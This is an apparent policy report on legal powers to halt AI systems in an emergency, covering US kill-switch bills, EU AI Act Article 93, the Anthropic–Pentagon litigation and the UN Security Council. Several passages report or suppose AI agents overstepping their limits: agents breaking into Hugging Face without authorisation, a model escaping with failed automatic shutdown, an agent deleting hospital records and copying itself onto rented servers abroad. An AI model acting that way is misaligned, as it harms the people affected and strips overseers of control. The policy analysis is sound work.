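On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, explains that the speech changed no law, because only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. No vote followed, and the speech gave no one the powers that a presidential declaration would unlock.

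Congress can create a shutdown power by passing a bill, without declaring an emergency. The speech was an argument for doing that. Sanders's own bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and has not advanced since. He plans to reintroduce it in January.

### Would monitoring do more good?

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants policymakers to focus on mandatory monitoring rather than kill switches, Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Gates told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet take over computers on their own and resist being shut down, and he said the debate over kill switches showed "how nontechnical various people are".

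The first part of that claim needs some qualification after the Hugging Face break-in. The second part holds up better, since OpenAI could end the test runs once it understood what was happening. But it only understood this almost eight weeks after the agents first used the internet without authorisation. A switch was available throughout, and better monitoring would have helped OpenAI use it sooner.

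Gates is right that a shutdown switch is useless to people who don't know they need it. However, when another OpenAI model escaped in September, the monitoring worked but the automatic shutdown failed.

Lieu makes a technical and a legal argument for the Kill Switch Act. In a statement quoted by Giella, he says AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport, and that powerful systems can "even resist human intervention". He also wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. Gates's objection does not address the legal argument, because monitoring would show officials that the Ohio model was in the hospitals' computers but wouldn't give them the power to make the company turn it off.

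Still, Gates has identified a weakness in the bill, which requires companies to report incidents they know about but not to watch their models closely enough to notice them. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, comes closer to what he wants. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time, and granting or revoking their access. Such standards could help in the case of the agent on rented computers, where nobody had a full list of its accounts. But the institute's standards are normally voluntary, so companies might not follow them unless another law or their customers required it.

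### Britain and the European Union

Britain faces a different problem from the United States because the main frontier developers are American. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded that the British government lacked the emergency powers to respond to an AI-enabled disaster, such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. TIME reported that the centre made 34 proposals, including powers to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. Companies would also have to report serious AI security incidents, and the government would hold regular exercises.

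The centre found a gap similar to the one in American law. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, said that ministers would be relying on legislation 20 or 50 years old that was not designed for AI. In a crisis requiring action within hours, he said, they might pull levers and find that "they're not really attached to anything".

Shaffer Shane did not expect Britain to prevent the release of dangerous models, and wanted the country to prepare for the consequences. A power to restrict access suits that aim, because Britain could enforce it at home. It would protect the public from criminals misusing a model through an ordinary account, but it would not stop an agent running on servers in America from attacking a British hospital. The centre hoped ministers would include its proposals in a long-delayed AI bill. A year later the government rejected calls for a kill switch.

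The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has a power of this kind. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows it to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. Providers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

The Commission would normally begin by asking the provider for information. If that wasn't enough, its AI Office could evaluate the model, with outside experts if necessary. It could demand access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by warning of a risk at EU level. The AI Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding.

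Some of these steps are optional. The Act allows a restriction or withdrawal where it is "necessary and appropriate", and does not specify a death toll or type of incident. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can skip this in urgent cases. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but would generally have to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspended the measure.

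Article 93 is broader than the Kill Switch Act in one way, because the Commission could act before anyone was hurt. But it covers only the European market, and the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. An order under Article 93 could have removed Fable from Europe, but would have been poorly suited to stopping OpenAI's research model.

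The table compares the EU's power with the three American bills.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | The company judges that it must stop its system | None; the ban and pause apply from the start | Action is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | The company | New cabinet-level department | European Commission |
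| What they can order | Suspend accounts, end access, stop or shut down the model | No government order | Remove dangerous capabilities; destroy superintelligence | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
| What companies must build | Means of carrying out each of those actions | A kill switch | No switch in the sponsors' summary | No general kill switch |
| Time limit | None | Not applicable | Ban permanent; pause lasts until the regulator is ready | None in Article 93 |
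| Appeal | Secretary, then federal appeals court | Not applicable | None in the sponsors' summary | EU courts |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | In a House committee | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September | In a Senate committee | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. They will decide which bills get a vote and which executives have to testify. Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, where he can hold hearings on AI, although his bill went to the Commerce Committee.

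Passing a shutdown law over the president's veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, and most bills first need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. According to Giella, Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, but Giella thinks AI might be an exception because it is one of the few subjects with support in both parties. Trump's remark that "we always have something to stop them" suggests that he wants the government to have a switch, but he also maintains that the government already has the legal powers it needs. If he believes that, he has little reason to sign the Kill Switch Act, even though it would make his orders easier to defend in court.

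Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators of both parties told the Associated Press in September that no legislation would advance, even though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for a slowdown. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment", which suggests that the Hugging Face break-in had not been alarming enough to prompt action.

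Before the election, the Senate's leaders were working on a compromise. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would let the government block the release of certain advanced models that it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws, which could undo whatever California does with its recommendations. The negotiators had not published a text by 14 September and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

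A power to block releases would cover the period before an incident, which the Kill Switch Act does not, but it might not help with models already on sale or used only inside a company. Thune and Cruz will lose their posts as majority leader and committee chair in January, so Democrats will have more say over whether the draft survives. They could also try to attach a shutdown power to legislation that Trump wants to sign, such as the annual defence bill.

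## What keeps a president's emergency order in check?

A president facing an AI emergency this winter would have none of the proposed new powers, and might have to choose between reading an old statute broadly and acting without one. If the company subject to the order sued, its lawyers would probably begin with Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills.

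### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman did not rely on a statute. A 1947 labour law let him ask a court to delay the strike, but he did not use it, and Congress had rejected a proposal to include a power of seizure in that law. The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could not take the mills.

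Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress has done. A president who acts with Congress's express or implied permission has the most power. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on the circumstances. A president who defies the express or implied will of Congress has the least power, and wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes.

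### Where an order to halt an AI system would fall

In the Ohio example, a company refuses to turn off a model that is deleting hospital records. If Congress had passed the AI Kill Switch Act, the president could order a shutdown under it with Congress's permission, and the company could only dispute the facts or argue that the order violated its constitutional rights. An allocation order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) would also have Congress's permission if a court agreed that "allocate" covers a safety shutdown. Otherwise, the president would need another source of power.

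If no statute authorised the order, the government would argue that Congress has never addressed AI shutdowns, which leaves the president in the zone of twilight during an obvious emergency. The company would answer that Congress has addressed them indirectly, by letting presidents close wire communication facilities only in war or under threat of war, and block private dealings only when a threat comes substantially from abroad. Closing a data centre in peacetime over a domestic threat would bypass both limits. The company might also argue that Congress considered several shutdown bills in 2026 and passed none, but this argument is weaker because bills still in committee have not been rejected.

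A judge might tolerate such an order for a few days while hospitals were under attack. The order would become harder to defend as weeks passed and Congress had time to act.

A company would also need to argue this point carefully. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic sued, claiming among other things that he had no authority to give that order. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that claim in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), although Anthropic won most of the case on other grounds. Lin wrote that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing, and that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The Ohio company would have a better claim, because ordering a private company to shut down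 goes much further than telling agencies what to buy.

### Could the president rely on war powers alone?

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief. In an 1863 case about Abraham Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, the Supreme Court accepted that a president may respond to an attack without waiting for Congress. An AI agent that disables hospitals could do as much damage as enemy saboteurs, and do it before Congress could meet. On this view, the president needs no statute to stop it.

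Truman made a similar argument during an actual war and lost. The Supreme Court held that his power as military commander did not let him seize steel mills at home, and Justice Jackson wrote that the president commands the armed forces, not the country's industries. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* concludes that the Court has "squarely rejected" the idea that an emergency lets a president defy a valid act of Congress. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds that a president's emergency powers come primarily from Congress.

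The comparison with Truman is imperfect because he wanted steel for a war overseas, while the Ohio order would stop an attack in progress on American soil. If a foreign government were directing the model, the war powers argument would be strong. If the model had malfunctioned, the attack would look more like an industrial accident. The government could then ask a judge for a temporary restraining order the same day, and the president would have to explain why that was too slow. Jackson saw a danger in leaving such decisions to the president alone, writing that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies" (quoted in Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*).

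### How Congress can end an emergency

A declared emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents routinely renew many emergencies. The president can also end one at any time. Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. In a 1983 immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot use such votes to undo executive decisions. Since 1985 Congress has therefore needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

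In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's border emergency. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and neither override vote reached two-thirds. Congress has succeeded more often when the president gave way. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* cites the COVID-19 emergency, which ended through a bipartisan resolution that Biden opposed but signed.

In August 2025, 48 national emergencies were in force, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. The oldest was the one Carter declared over Iran. Trump had by then declared nine in seven months, compared with 13 in his entire first term, according to The New Republic. An AI emergency would join a long list that few members of Congress follow closely.

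Democrats will be able to pass a resolution ending an emergency in January with a simple majority in each chamber, because these resolutions can't be filibustered. But the National Emergencies Act gives each chamber up to 18 days to vote, and the June halt of Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days. Ending an emergency also wouldn't undo orders that never depended on one, such as a Defense Production Act order or the June export controls. Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to reverse those.

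### What a company could claim in court

A company might first argue that a halt violates its right to free speech under the First Amendment, because the order would stop a chatbot from producing text and people from reading it. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to say that it does. Even if the output is speech, the Ohio company would have trouble with this argument, because the government's reason for stopping the model would be what it does to hospital computers, not what it writes.

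Retaliation is a more promising claim for a company that has criticised the government. Under the test Lin applied, the company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. A real attack on hospitals would make that easy to prove, but the government might struggle if it halted one critic's model and left similar models running.

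The Fifth Amendment gives the company two further claims. The first is that the government must give it notice and a chance to respond before taking away something it has a right to. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need for speed. In an urgent case, the government may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. Lin found no urgency in Anthropic's case and ruled that the company should have had a hearing first. She based her ruling on the damage to its reputation and its lost right to compete for government work, and did not decide whether it had also lost property.

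The other claim is that a halt takes private property for public use, which requires compensation. In 1942 the government ordered non-essential gold mines to close so that miners would work elsewhere, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that it owed the owners nothing. A company ordered to shut down a dangerous model would probably have an even weaker case, because the mine owners had endangered nobody. If it won, the company would receive only money, perhaps years later, and would not get the model back.

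Courts can move quickly by their own standards. A judge can hear a request for a temporary order within hours. In the steel case, a trial judge ruled against Truman three weeks after the seizure, and the Supreme Court did so within eight. Anthropic sued over its blacklisting on 9 March 2026 and won a preliminary injunction from Judge Lin 17 days later, on 26 March. That was fast for a complicated case, but a halt can do most of its good or harm in that time.

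A judge will review the order before the model stops if the company refuses to obey and the government goes to court, but may never see it if the company obeys, as Anthropic did in June.

### Frazier's case against wider powers

Some critics think the existing powers are already too broad. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that growing concern about catastrophic or existential risk from AI threatens to normalise the use of emergency powers by state and federal officials "before any actual emergency occurs". If a frightening prediction is enough to justify emergency rule, officials can use these powers without waiting for the predicted event.

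Many Americans already worry about AI, so a president who declared an AI emergency might meet little resistance. After the summer's incidents, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen cited a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

Frazier's worry also fits a longer history. In a summary posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), the law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin say many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks that the executive can invoke at will". The concern extends beyond libertarians. Goitein, of the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, calls emergency rule a hallmark of authoritarian regimes and warns that leaders may exploit or invent crises.

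The June order is good evidence for Frazier's argument, because officials acted on what hackers might do with Anthropic's models before anyone had used them for a serious attack. But waiting for an actual emergency is also risky. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face for eight days before the company began stopping the test runs, and a more capable system could do far more damage in that time. Frazier's argument is weaker against a power that requires evidence about a particular model than against one that officials can use based on a general fear of AI.

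### The case for defining the power in advance

Supporters of new legislation reply that presidents will act in a crisis whatever the law says, so Congress should decide beforehand what they must prove and to whom. A law could provide the published standard, hearing and appeal that Anthropic lacked in June, and a judge could then check the government's evidence against that standard.

The Civitas Institute argues that Congress did not write the DPA to let presidents vet AI models before release, and that the president currently has no legal basis for doing so. But it wants lawmakers and officials to develop a new framework that protects hospitals, dams and banks. Kornbluh (2026) is more impatient, and says in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that an AI emergency has already arrived.

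Legal scholars have had a similar argument about emergencies in general. Under Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos's framework, "Emergency Powers for Good", broad consensus is one of the conditions that can make an emergency measure legitimate. Critics objected in Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, that consensus doesn't justify abusing emergency powers. Chachko and Linos replied there that courts would apply their test only in stable democracies, where judges actively review emergency measures and the measures have clear end dates. The critics' point matters for AI because a frightened majority could supply the consensus. The reply works only if judges review the president's order, and no judge ever ruled on the June order.

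### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A fight over military contracts gives both sides some evidence. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which can shut a supplier out of military contracts, or he might use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential.

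Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline Trump issued his order to the federal agencies and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the changeover. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk label and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) identifies this as the first such label for an American company. The government never carried out its Defense Production Act threat, so no court has ruled on whether the Act could force a developer to remove a model's restrictions.

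The Pentagon says that Anthropic, a private company, was trying to control lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Anthropic says that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, that existing law had not caught up with AI surveillance, and that the government was punishing it for saying so in public. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

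Anthropic also gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot alter or shut down a Claude model once the military has deployed it. A halt order to Anthropic would therefore leave those copies running. The president would have to tell the Pentagon to switch them off.

#### Two courts, two results

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and broken the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage military systems. The government's only justification for the label was a four-page memo dated one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The day after Hegseth formally signed the label, Michael emailed Anthropic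 that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The federal appeals court in Washington was much more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the label imposed under the second statute while the case went on. MeriTalk quotes the court as comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court upheld that label by two votes to one on 25 September, finding "ample support" for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in mid-November, so for now the second label stands while the first is unlawful.

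The dispute supports Frazier's broader concern about misuse. Officials threatened to use a law meant for national defence needs to win an argument over contract terms, even though there was no emergency. The dispute is weaker evidence for his particular fear, because the officials were not responding to a predicted AI catastrophe.

The Anthropic case also gives some support to those who want defined powers. Lin found that no statute authorised the most improvised measure, Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Government lawyers had already retreated from the ban, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The government based the supply chain risk labels on statutes, and one label survived. A defined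 power gives judges a standard for testing an order, but it may also help a bad order survive.

### Which safeguards would help?

Published criteria would do the most to help a company challenge an order. The first supply chain statute required Hegseth to find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The record did not show that anyone had considered one, which helped Anthropic win. A shutdown law could require the same finding, along with a description of what the model had done. Very precise criteria could omit a danger nobody had imagined, so Congress might allow orders on other grounds but make them expire sooner.

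An independent technical finding would guard against simple mistakes. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works and that the company could easily have corrected the misunderstanding. The government's AI testing centre could examine a model before a halt, but Kornbluh notes that it is still part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary ordered the June halt. Its staff would be judging evidence for their own boss. In a fast-moving attack, there might be time only for a short preliminary finding, with a fuller one within days.

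Automatic expiry has support across party lines, but the time limits usually proposed are too long for AI. The Cato Institute wants declared emergencies to end within about 20 days unless Congress approves them. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have set the limit at 30 days. Schmidt, in *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, reports that the bill passed House and Senate committees in 2024 with only one vote against, but that nobody had reintroduced it in the next Congress when he wrote. The entire June halt was shorter than either limit.

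A limit of a few days would suit AI better, provided that the official who issued the order could not keep renewing it alone. The Energy Department did that with its order for the Michigan coal plant. Surveillance law offers a better model. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve wiretaps on suspected foreign agents without a warrant, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A shutdown law could similarly let the government stop a model at once but require a judge's approval to keep it off for more than a week.

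That would also bring an order before a court even if the company chose to obey it. The judge would probably defer to the government in the first few days, as the Washington appeals court did in April, and some of the evidence might be secret. Officials would still have to settle on one explanation and defend it, which they did not have to do in June.

Congress is too slow to check the technical case for a particular halt. It should still receive each order and the evidence for it within a day or two, so that its members can compare orders over several months and ask why one company keeps receiving them while its competitors do not.

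## What could the United Nations do in an AI emergency?

The UN Security Council could order a worldwide halt to an AI system if its members agreed to one. Under the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that created the organisation, the Council can make decisions that all 193 member states must carry out. By contrast, an American halt order applies only to models that American companies control, and the EU's power under Article 93 covers only the European market.

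### What the Security Council can order

Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, so the Council decides what counts, much as a president decides what counts as a national emergency. It has applied the phrase to civil wars, terrorism and, in September 2014, the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The Ebola decision is the closest precedent for losing control of an AI system, because the threat didn't come from an attack.

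The Council has never made such a finding about AI, but some governments think it could. In September 2026 France argued that AI is a matter for the Council because it gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Liberia's ambassador said that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", as quoted in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

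The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* describes the link between AI and Article 39 as underdeveloped. It adds that governments designed the Council to deal with identifiable actors and conduct traceable to them. The Ebola finding suggests that the Council can recognise a threat without a culprit. But the Council still has to tell somebody what to do, which is difficult if nobody knows whose AI agent is causing the harm.

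After finding a threat, the Council can use Article 41 to order measures short of force. The Charter's examples include cutting economic relations and communications. A resolution on AI could require every state to stop anyone on its territory from running a named model, storing its weights or selling computing power to its developer. It could also require states to search for copies and preserve activity records for investigators.

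The Security Council has a precedent for giving every government the same instructions. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted resolution 1373, which required all states to freeze terrorists' funds and make financing terrorism a crime. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) traces the Council's counter-terrorism machinery back to that resolution.

Article 42 lets the Council use force if measures short of force are inadequate. The Council has no army, so it authorises willing states to act, as it did in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. In an AI emergency, it might authorise them to bomb a data centre that the host country refused to switch off.

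The Security Council can move quickly when its members agree. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened and imposed a trade embargo four days later.

### Five vetoes

A Security Council resolution ordering a halt would need votes in favour from nine of the 15 members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution.

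A permanent member can also vote when its own interests are at stake. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement measures under Articles 41 and 42. The United States could therefore veto an order against OpenAI, and China could veto one against Z.ai or Moonshot. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so one of these two governments could protect almost any company the Council might want to stop.

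During the COVID-19 pandemic, a dispute between the United States and China delayed even a mild Security Council resolution. The World Health Organization (WHO) described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March 2020, but the Council did not adopt a resolution about it until 1 July, largely because the two countries disagreed over whether to mention the WHO. The resolution called for ceasefires and required no sacrifice from either country.

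Agreement would be easier if no permanent member wanted to protect the system. Suppose an agent has copied itself onto rented computers in 40 countries, and its developer has lost control and asks for help. The American government might want a resolution, because a resolution could oblige the other 39 governments to look for copies outside American jurisdiction. The same might be true if a criminal group had stolen a model. Even so, many of those governments would need days to find the right machines, and the agent could move in the meantime.

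The Council could prepare for such a case by creating a specialist AI body, but *Aware but Unwired* finds that the permanent members are too divided to agree on one. It recommends smaller steps, such as holding regular briefings on AI and clarifying when an AI-related danger would fall under Article 39. Even wording can be hard to agree on, as in September 2026, when Global Issues reported tense talks over the language on new technology in a statement about terrorism.

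### From a resolution to a company

The Charter binds states, so a Council resolution would not directly bind Anthropic or OpenAI. Each government would have to use its own law to make companies comply. Britain has a general law for this purpose, the United Nations Act 1946, which lets ministers put Article 41 measures into effect by order.

In the United States, section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president carry out Article 41 measures by restricting economic relations and communications with foreign countries. The president can also restrict dealings "involving any property subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and does not have to declare a national emergency first.

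This law might offer an indirect way to stop the Ohio company's model. If the model had also broken into hospitals in Canada, the United States could vote for a Council resolution ordering all states to stop it, and the president could then invoke the 1945 Act at home. Government lawyers would argue that the data centre is property under American jurisdiction. The company would reply that Congress wrote the section for foreign sanctions, and that a president should not gain the power to order a shutdown at home by voting for a UN resolution. Presidents have used the section for sanctions such as those on Rhodesia, and a court might hesitate to extend it to an American company's use of its own computers.

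Without a statute of this kind, a resolution would have little legal force in an American court. In 1976 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let private plaintiffs enforce a UN Security Council resolution on Namibia, because the resolution did not itself create rights they could rely on.

Judges can also strike down the measures that put a resolution into effect. The EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because his name was on a UN Security Council sanctions list. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, finding that he had been unable to see or answer the evidence against him. A European AI company under a UN halt order could make a similar complaint.

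### What the General Assembly can do

When a veto blocks the Council, its members can take the matter to the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote and nobody has a veto. The Assembly's Uniting for Peace resolution, adopted in 1950 during the Korean War, allows it to meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours if any nine Council members or a majority of UN members request it. The Council's vote to call the session counts as procedural, so a permanent member can't veto it.

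This procedure worked quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia vetoed a Council resolution on 25 February 2022, and two days later the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia ignored the demand.

The Assembly had no legal means of enforcing it. The Charter lets the Assembly bind members on some of the UN's internal affairs, such as how much each pays towards the budget, but on peace and security the Assembly can only make recommendations. Under Article 11, it must refer any question that requires action to the Security Council.

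A recommendation can still influence governments that want to act. In 1951 the Assembly recommended an embargo on sending arms and strategic goods to China, and many of America's allies applied it. In an AI emergency, it could recommend that states stop hosting a model or selling chips to its developer. That might help a government that needed political support at home, and the developer would find it harder to dismiss the danger as one country's opinion. A company in California would have no legal duty to comply unless American law imposed one.

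### The Security Council meets on frontier AI

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026, more than ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, France chaired the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

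The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. All four wanted better information about incidents, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes their proposals. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Altman wanted rapid reporting and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share complete records of their agents' actions.

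Altman made his request on the day Australia's prime minister revealed the Medicare breach. The breach would have come to light much sooner under a reporting system with a deadline.

The speakers' other requests were mostly about preventing emergencies. Amodei asked for narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common testing standards and ways to verify that countries were keeping their commitments. Altman also wanted common standards, and said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Of these proposals, licensing comes closest to a power to halt AI systems, because a regulator that grants a licence can usually suspend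 it.

Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them in a race. He told the Council, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Altman and Amodei both promised to slow down when safety required it, but ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for pacing frontier AI development.

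#### Where the permanent members stand

Britain wants to continue the discussion in the G20, a group of major economies that it will lead in 2027. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). When a member of parliament later asked whether the government's G20 plans would cover AI-enabled cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure, a minister replied on 27 November that details would follow the Miami summit, as recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The G20 works by consensus and can't bind its members. They include the United States, whose president rejects global AI rules, as Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) notes.

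President Trump called international AI oversight a "globalist scheme" the day before the Council met (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that concerns about control were no reason to pause AI development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He had taken much the same position at a Council debate a year earlier (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

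The United States is more willing to deal with China directly. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that, before President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, the two governments had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation later referred to a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents. Such a deal could help one government warn the other about an escaped agent, which is a much smaller concession than letting an international body decide how to respond.

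China supports a larger role for the UN. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries should improve their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI, and that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Fu also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China initiated. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

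But China's support has limits. Fu said each country had the right to choose its own AI technology and warned against "digital hegemony", apparently a criticism of the United States. At another Council debate on 24 November, Fu opposed using technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). China could easily call a foreign demand to switch off a model in Beijing hegemony or interference. Its statements are compatible with a UN system for sharing warnings, but they don't show that it would accept a binding order against a Chinese company.

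Russia's representative said that each state should decide its own controls and that international talks should proceed by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). France wanted governments to write common rules through the UN. Judging by these statements, only France and Britain are clearly asking for new international rules with some force.

The American position rules out a new body, but not necessarily the use of the Council's existing powers. If a Chinese open-weight model were running an attack on American hospitals from servers around the world, Washington might well ask the Council to act under Article 41, and the main obstacle would then be China's veto.

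### The health emergency model

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, already let the WHO declare a global emergency without a vote by governments. A government has 48 hours to assess reports of an urgent health event. If the event might be an international emergency, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. The WHO can also follow up on unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them.

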